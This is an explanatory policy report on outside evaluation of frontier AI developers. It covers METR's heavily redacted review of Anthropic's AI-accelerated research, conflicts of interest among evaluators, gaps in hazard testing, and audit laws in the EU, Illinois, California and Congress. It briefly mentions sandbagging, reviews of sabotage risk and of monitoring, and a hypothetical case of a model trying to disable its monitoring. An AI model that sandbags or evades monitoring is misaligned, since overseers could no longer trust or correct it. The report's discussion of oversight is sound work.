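METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

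METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says that every redaction that mattered to its conclusions is covered there or in the text. But some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the information itself, so readers may not always know exactly what they are missing. These are the main gaps, arranged by question:

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld from readers |
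|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI results and an overall judgement of about twice the earlier rate | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| What is causing it? | The judgement that AI is responsible for most of it, and summaries of polls and interviews | Exactly what is driving it |
| What could slow it down? | The finding that METR saw no major bottleneck | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
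| What did METR examine? | A summary of the types of data | The detailed description |

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

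His safety argument is plausible. If a technique had doubled the pace of research at one company, publishing it could speed up research at others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

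An evaluator who has seen the full text of a report could help readers by judging the redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using four criteria that included the redactions' scope. This gives readers an informed opinion on whether Anthropic removed too much, although they still have to trust METR.

Evaluators' publication rights were weaker in some earlier projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers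 of the summary would not know whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

METR has better terms in Anthropic's embedded programme. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR can publicly argue that a redaction is unjustified. Most of what Anthropic removed in November does not obviously belong to any of those three categories, so a similar report could contain much more evidence if the company follows the new terms. That also depends on the full list of categories and how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

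### What can readers still learn from a redacted report?

Readers can at least take METR's overall conclusion as its real opinion, since Anthropic had no power to change it. They can also judge part of the evidence themselves, because the AECI estimate comes with a confidence interval and several alternative analyses, one of which puts the acceleration as low as 1.1. A reader who gave no weight to METR's private evidence could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, but should be less sure that it had doubled.

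It is less clear whether the missing evidence would strengthen the case. thezvi thinks METR is implying that it would, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. An unredacted report might therefore have led to a better-informed argument without settling it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

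If Anthropic later releases the models that METR saw under codenames, outside researchers may be able to check some of the results by testing the models and comparing scores. They still could not check how much of the progress came from AI, because that requires the company's internal records.

Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote publicly with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup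 of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate on that figure, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the company was so close to two. METR thinks the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator who had seen only the public version would have had no basis for this criticism.

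The difference could affect how Anthropic applies its safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

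### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who examines them. A company can influence a report without editing it if the evaluator hopes to be invited back. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it could not do them without access.

METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise the companies anyway. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of newer evidence. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic later gave METR its highest level of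 access.

SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid an unfavourable review, even if nobody at Anthropic intends to reward a favourable one. Anthropic could remove that incentive by deciding on SecureBio's access before it reads the review.

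A commercial evaluator may have other business that depends on the developer. CNA reports that Anthropic is working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, that covers evaluations and adversarial testing. A consultancy can also earn money by helping clients use models such as Claude, so it could lose more by offending the developer than the evaluation work is worth. But Accenture also has a reputation for competent work to protect.

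At OpenAI, Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Because Goodfire might receive another such offer, it is not the best choice to decide whether OpenAI's models are safe, even though the refusal suggests that it values its independence.

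## Which hazards get documented, and which are missed?

A redaction hides a finding that an evaluator has already made. Many hazards never get that far, because nobody tests for them or because the tests miss them. The chance that an existing hazard becomes public through testing is the product of three chances, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

chance of becoming public = chance that someone tests for it × chance that a test finds it × chance that someone publishes the finding

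Suppose a new model has two faults. As a coding agent, it occasionally slips malicious code into a project, and as a chatbot, it gives worse medical advice in Zulu than in English. The figures are invented:

| | Malicious code | Worse advice in Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tests for it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A test finds it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Someone publishes the finding | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| It becomes public | 0.378 | 0.054 |

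Both faults are equally real, but the malicious code is seven times as likely to become public. A tester with an ordinary account needs nobody's approval to publish, so the Zulu fault is more likely to be published once found, but few people look for it. Publishing every finding about Zulu would raise its chance of becoming public only from 5.4% to 6%. Testing for it as often as for malicious code would raise that chance to 24%.

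Finding no report is sometimes only weak evidence that a fault doesn't exist. If a reader initially gives each fault a 50% chance of existing and then finds no report, the same figures imply that the chance falls to 38% for the malicious code but only to 49% for the Zulu advice.

The model is a simplification. Its three chances may affect each other, because evaluators may choose hazards they expect to find and to be allowed to publish. It also leaves out false alarms, how serious each hazard is, and how much attention a finding gets. Most importantly, it covers only testing. Suppose users and journalists have a 30% chance of exposing the Zulu fault and a 5% chance of exposing the malicious code. The chances that each hazard becomes public by any route are then 34% and 41%, so most of the gap disappears. But by the time users expose the Zulu fault, some of them will already have followed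 the bad advice.

### What developers and outsiders report

Nobody has measured the three chances directly, but researchers have counted what gets published. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. On bias, for example, a report got 0 for not mentioning it, 1 for a vague assurance, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand or repeat the test. Two people who independently scored a sample of 390 items gave the same score on 85% of them.

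| Subject | Developers' release reports that mention it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

Each model's result in a source counts as one outside result, so a paper that tests 20 models counts 20 times. The percentages are also based on lenient scoring. For environmental cost, for example, a developer got a point just for naming the chips it used, because a reader could estimate emissions from that.

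Reuel and colleagues emphasise the difference between the developers' average score (0.77) and the outsiders' (2.64). This comparison makes developers' reporting look more careless than it is. A developer's release report gets a zero for every subject it omits, but an outside paper about bias isn't marked down for omitting labour. About two-thirds of the release reports' scores are zeros, and without them the average is roughly 1.7. Outsiders still give more detail, but about half of the difference comes from subjects that developers don't mention.

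Reporting on environmental cost has fallen sharply. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The decline that Reuel and colleagues describe in reporting on bias is less clear, because the bias score in the last quarter they studied was the highest since early 2023.

In interviews with ten people who build or evaluate models, one said that the environment "has become a touchy subject", so companies report nothing rather than look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A reader of the release reports can't tell whether a company tested and didn't publish the results or never tested at all. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so these views may not be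 typical.

Two later sources support this. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the model cards (short reports published with a model) of 26 code-writing models on 20 questions about ethical sourcing. It found no evidence for 55% of the model-question pairs, and the most neglected questions were mostly about labour and social effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for fairness, safety and similar subjects. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the latter. The Stanford report acknowledges that developers do test for such problems internally, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

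### How does this compare with hacking, weapons and loss of control?

Reuel and colleagues left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they cover other hazards, such as biosecurity. Their figures therefore can't show that biological risk gets more attention than bias.

The best evidence for a difference is what the developers commission and promise. The 13 outside organisations they had named by June 2026 worked on subjects such as hacking, weapons, deception and jailbreaks. None is listed as working on bias, privacy, labour, environmental cost or less-resourced languages (those with relatively little text for training and testing). Emotional dependence is harder to classify because Google's evaluators covered manipulation, which overlaps with it.

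The companies' safety frameworks, which explain how each developer will manage catastrophic risks, have a similar focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria. The frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that many frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and with tendencies such as sandbagging. A company may do more than it commits to in its framework, but a framework about catastrophes gives staff little reason to check whether a model's advice in Zulu is bad.

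Public benchmarks seem to show the opposite imbalance. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into the categories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without human help.

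The sorting looks questionable. Three in ten of the questions come from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, yet only about 7% of all questions fall outside the invention and unreliability categories. The language model seems to have put many of BBQ's questions under headings other than bias. The choice of benchmarks also matters more than the number of questions suggests. Prandi and colleagues did not include a specialist biology test from SecureBio among their six benchmarks, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) later drew 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks to measure the four main risks in the EU code, which include cyberattacks and loss of control.

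These findings are consistent if there are two kinds of testing. Benchmarks about facts, reasoning and bias are cheap to run and have thousands of questions. Tests of hacking or biological misuse have far fewer tasks, but UK AISI can spend five months building one. Counting questions therefore greatly understates the scale of specialist testing.

Even safety benchmarks are rarely designed to find unexpected risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that most test predefined risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard set of jailbreaks. Only 72 (34%) documented their blind spots.

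Failures in less-resourced languages are among the easiest hazards for outsiders to test for, because they usually need only an ordinary account and someone who speaks the language or dialect. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect, according to Stanford HAI. But such a test measures accuracy, and a model that answers most questions correctly in Slovenian may still give dangerous answers to a few.

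Emotional dependence gets little attention even from academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI by five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with a broad group of risks in everyday use, such as persuasive or addictive features, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance. Conflicts of interest can't easily explain the universities' low figure, although a lack of data might. The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and left out companies' system cards, so they may have missed some of the work.

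### Hazards that came to light without an evaluator

Journalists exposed some of the best-known harms from earlier automated systems. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the Dutch child benefit scandal. Neither case involved a frontier model, but in both, the important evidence was what had happened to people, which testing the software alone would not have shown.

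The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more people looking for incidents. The database's editors check each case by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the results are skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents. The OECD has a similar monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in several languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so either total reflects the counting method as much as the amount of harm.

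The dispute over Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, reached the public through the courts. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The allegations had not been proven when the paper appeared in May 2025.

An outside tester with an ordinary account could have checked whether a bot encouraged self-harm in a single conversation, but not whether months of conversation made a teenager dependent on it. Testing for dependence would have required either a long study of minors, which an ethics board might well reject, or the company's records of how its customers behaved. Access to the model's weights would not have helped much. The hazard may have gone undocumented because nobody tested for dependence, because someone tested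 for it using only short conversations, or because the company knew about the problem and did not publish it.

The failure in the Grok scandal of 2025–26, by contrast, was easy to find. Anyone who asked the chatbot to undress a person in a photograph could see whether it complied. The legal risk explains why outsiders did not measure the worst abuse, but not why nobody raised the alarm sooner, since researchers could have used pictures of themselves or of consenting adults. Most likely, either nobody ran the test in time, or xAI ran it and failed to act on the result. xAI had named no outside evaluators for Grok 4.1, and more access for outsiders might have helped. But a lack of access can't explain the failure inside the company, which already had full access to its own model.

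Evaluators can use documented incidents to decide what to test next. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) bases a child-safety evaluation on expert advice and incident records, partly because evaluators who take their categories from theory or regulation may miss failures in real products. This approach should make evaluators more likely to test for known harms. But an evaluation built from incidents has the same gaps as the incident records, and it can't cover harms that haven't happened yet.

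### Does the press follow well-funded evaluators?

Allaham and colleagues used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI described in 31,252 freely available news articles and sort them by type of risk. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common type, so press coverage in this period did not mainly follow the hazards that well-funded evaluators now study. Right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning ones emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks.

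*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed coverage in 27 countries and also found that societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came second to last, and environmental risks came last. The six-country study ranked environmental risks higher, possibly because it combined them with socioeconomic risks in a single category. Articles about jobs and inequality may account for most of that category.

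Neither study covers the period when outside evaluators became prominent. In 2026, news agencies reported on UK AISI's hacking tests and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so well-funded evaluators can get attention, but this doesn't show that they determine which hazards the press covers. An AI agent breaking into a real company is newsworthy whether or not anyone has tested for it, and the Hugging Face attack was public before METR investigated it.

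To separate these effects, a researcher could count articles about each hazard for several months before and after a major evaluation, and compare the counts with those for hazards with no new evaluation. She would have to leave out evaluations that followed a real incident, because the incident could have caused the coverage.

Incident databases take many of their cases from newspapers, so they aren't an independent check. A failure that affects only speakers of a language with few journalists could be missing from the evaluations, the press and the databases.

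### Are there good reasons for the imbalance?

The most obvious reason to concentrate on weapons and hacking is that they could do the most damage. A hazard with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people causes 1,000 deaths on average, as many as one that is certain to kill 1,000. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms may be irreversible or so large that society can't learn from its mistakes. By contrast, a company that finds its model gives worse advice in Zulu can usually correct this for future users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts misuse, crime and attacks on critical systems among the risks that are already most pressing, so the case for testing them doesn't depend only on rare catastrophes.

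Severity is a good reason to spend more on the worst hazards, but it does not obviously explain the choices among the others. Of the seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues studied, sensitive content got the most attention. One interviewee explained that companies see toxic output as more of a reputational risk than bias or unequal performance. Reporting on environmental impact fell even though training frontier models was hardly becoming less resource-intensive.

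Regulation may reinforce the imbalance. The EU's code of practice lists four specific systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the code hardly refers to fundamental rights, apart from a limited mention under manipulation. A developer with a fixed budget has an incentive to test those four risks first. But the code can't have created the imbalance, because some companies had published safety frameworks with a similar focus before it came out in July 2025.

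Some harms also can't be found by testing the model. For example, prompting it won't reveal what the developer paid the people who labelled its training data. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that evaluators mostly need "not access to model weights but attention to outcomes", meaning what happened to the people whom a system scored, flagged or advised. It draws on ten years of audits led by affected communities, so its view reflects both experience and a commitment to one method. That view seems right for a system that decides who receives a benefit, but wrong for an unreleased model that might help someone make a virus, because evaluators want to act before there are outcomes to study.

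Secrecy about dangerous findings reduces the imbalance. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off in which publishing information makes it easier to hold a company to account but can also help people who want to cause harm. An evaluator who gets a virus recipe from a model should withhold the details, while one who finds gender bias can usually publish everything. The public record therefore probably understates how much evaluators know about weapons and hacking. Withheld findings may explain why particular biological hazards are missing, but not why labour and privacy get so little attention.

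### How much does access explain?

The evidence that access matters is strong for some hazards and almost absent for others:

| Hazard | What an outsider mainly needs | Evidence that access is the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, hacking | Versions with safeguards off | Good: SecureBio found a fault that customers could not have seen |
| Working conditions | The company's employment and contract records | Fairly good: outsiders published no results at all |
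| Environmental cost | Records of computing and energy use, or the weights | Moderate: outsiders can estimate the cost but often lack the data |
| Privacy | Knowledge of the training data | Plausible: a tester can't easily tell whether a model remembered a phone number or guessed it |
| Emotional dependence | Usage records, or long studies of users | Plausible, but universities could run some of these studies without the developer |
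| Bias, less-resourced languages | Often just an ordinary account and people who know the language or group | Weak: outsiders already publish hundreds of results |

Access probably explains specialists' extensive knowledge of biological misuse and hacking better than it explains why other people know so little about bias. Finding language failures seems to depend more on money, local knowledge and a reason to look than on access. But the terms of an ordinary account still matter when a tester wants to find out whether a translated request gets past a model's safeguards.

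Comparing open-weight models with closed ones partly tests whether a lack of access keeps outsiders from documenting a hazard. If it does, reports on open models should cover that hazard in more detail. Reuel and colleagues estimated that open models had about twice the odds of a higher score for financial cost and about 1.8 times the odds for environmental cost, although the 95% interval for environmental cost just included no difference. They found no clear difference for bias or unequal performance, which fits the idea that testers can study those without the weights.

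This test is inconclusive. The regression combined outside reports with developers' own, and Reuel and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger culture of transparency among developers of open models. The regression also measured how detailed the reports were, so it could have missed an effect of access on the number of tests.

Their public dataset would allow a better comparison because it includes both open and closed models from the same company, with six open and nine closed from Google, and eight open and three closed from Mistral. A researcher could compare how often outsiders tested each hazard in a company's open and closed models. This would remove some of the differences in company culture, though the closed models might still attract more attention because more people use them. A developer could get a clearer answer by offering qualified applicants extra access by lottery,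 then comparing the hazards that winners and losers documented over the following year.

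## Can laws and funding schemes widen access?

A developer would have to volunteer for such a lottery. A law could instead require developers to admit outside testers, and a fund could cover costs for people who can't afford to test. So far, the new American laws on outside evaluators mostly cover compliance audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows the law and its own written policies. An auditor can do this without trying to make a model fail.

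The table shows the main instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who gains access, and to what | Who chooses the evaluator | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | The European Commission or its experts; the model itself | The Commission | No duty to publish findings |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Qualified outsiders; versions with the fewest safeguards and the chain of thought | The developer | Summaries, where needed |
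| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | One auditor; all necessary materials | The developer | A redacted report and a summary |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Nobody by right | The developer, if it wants an audit | The criteria for state-approved auditors |
| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | Nobody by right | Not covered | A register of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody by right | Not covered | The developer's own safety framework and reports |
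| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Auditors; unredacted records for those who assess the largest developers | The developer | A redacted audit report |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor; access undefined | The company | No enforceable duty |

### The EU

The EU has the strongest power on the list. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can itself evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or by other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it might not reach one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

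Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets out when they need independent assessments, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. Signatories must have qualified outsiders test a model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become a common excuse while so few groups qualify.

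After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. Charnock and colleagues try to define this kind of access with three levels, AL1 to AL3. This requirement could help newcomers more than anything else in the table, because they could apply under published criteria instead of waiting for an invitation.

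Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company will name an outside evaluator. Mistral and xAI both accepted the code's safety chapter in 2025, yet neither had named one by June 2026. They may have qualified for an exception or seen little urgency before the Commission could impose fines. Meta declined to sign but named eight evaluators.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper (*The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety,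 and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to follow its own framework. If that framework promises a biology test before every release, the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran the test, but perhaps not whether the test could have detected a dangerous model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements, so a conscientious auditor could raise that question anyway.

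The developer decides what to redact, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to see the full report, so the attorney general may have to enforce the law using a document redacted by the company under investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose sending some regulators the unredacted text, which would fix this.

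New York's RAISE Act follows the same template as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits. These laws may help outsiders decide what to test, but they don't give them access to a model. Illinois also requires developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, though a company could presumably comply by reporting that none were involved.

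### California

California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Companies, universities and nonprofits can all apply. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

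No developer has to hire an auditor. An earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered an incentive to do so. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This removes legal protection that developers could have gained by paying a lenient auditor, but it also gives them much less reason to pay for an audit.

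From 1 January 2029, the second law bans unregistered people from selling or conducting covered AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a university group that attacks a chatbot for a research paper won't have to register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, which may give accounting firms an advantage.

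AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version is more practical in a small labour market, but it allows auditors to apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws. It would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's protections were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk,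 it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

The developer would still choose its verifier, but the licensing rules might limit the verifier's temptation to be lenient. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it adequately. However, the bill defines protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic and disagree. A new firm may not want to enter a market where it could lose its licence over such a judgement.

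The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January. It has sponsors from both parties. Democrats have since won both chambers, but it is unclear what the party will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If a similar bill passes, it will probably override the Illinois audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit.

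A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would guarantee testing by an outside party, but that party would be a single government department.

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised in the White House accord of 29 September to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four embedded assessors. However, Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord.

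### How much can an audit prove?

Illinois law requires an audit, and the FRONTIER Act would too, but neither appears to specify how much confidence the audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues propose specifying this with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. These are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

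| Level | Evidence behind the conclusion | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
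| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its models have never tried to disable its monitoring. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might read logs the developer selected. In an AAL-2 audit, she might choose the logs herself and interview the engineers who run the monitoring. To reach AAL-4, she would also have to establish that nobody had deleted logs before she arrived. She couldn't do that with interviews alone, because the people she interviewed might have deleted the logs themselves.

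METR's recent work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, since it used internal records and staff interviews. Two audits could both satisfy the Illinois law yet deserve very different levels of trust. Requiring each report to state its assurance level would take almost no effort and would let readers tell them apart.

### Who should pay?

Enron is the usual warning about auditors paid by their clients. Koivula and Tlaie recount that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour, but don't give the size of the effect. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted auditors' consulting work and set up a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, but those companies still pay their own auditors.

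Financial auditing therefore suggests that payment by the client can be tolerable if someone else checks the auditor's work. AI evaluation has no equivalent of that board. Evaluators' mistakes may also take longer to surface, because a company with false accounts tends to run out of money eventually, while an evaluator who misses a rare catastrophic risk could look competent for decades.

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million, about 11 times what METR received in contributions in 2024. Assessors would rotate between companies so that none became too close to one developer.

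Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending. The FRONTIER Act's measure of AI development spending would work better, since it includes the money however the company books it. At a rate of 0.05%, though, a developer that spent $10 billion over three years would pay only about $1.7 million a year. Raising $10 million a year from that developer would take a rate of 0.3%.

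Companies could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after an unwelcome report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Levi and colleagues note a small precedent in Illinois, which can charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. Extending that charge to the audits would require new legislation and much more money.

Governments can direct public grants to hazards that companies neglect, such as dangerous advice in Zulu. UK AISI already helps to fund METR. But governments have their own interests, so a British or American grant-maker may hesitate to fund a study that embarrasses a leading AI company from its own country. Budgets can also change after an election.

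Germany's TÜV began after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their steam boilers. Because the association also insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to be strict. That incentive is harder to reproduce for AI, since one failure could affect thousands of customers at once and insurers have few past disasters to base prices on. The modern TÜV organisations are a model for accreditation more than for funding, because drivers pay for their own vehicle inspections but can't negotiate the standard their brakes must meet.

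Shared public computing would help universities run open-weight models, both to test them and to use them to grade other models' outputs. It would help less with testing closed models, because developers don't normally release the weights for others to run. Free tokens from the developer would be more useful for those tests, ideally distributed by a fund so that the company couldn't withdraw them from its critics.

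None of these schemes entitles an evaluator to examine an unreleased model. A levy would therefore work best alongside a right of access like the Commission's, with a public body or the fund choosing who uses that right.

### Would new evaluators get in?

The American measures seem likely to help established evaluators and large professional firms most. Illinois requires demonstrated competence, and Koivula and Tlaie's fund would require a track record in red teaming. Both requirements are sensible, but a group can't build a record on unreleased models until someone lets it test one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work, so a university virologist could contribute to an assessment without her own licence.

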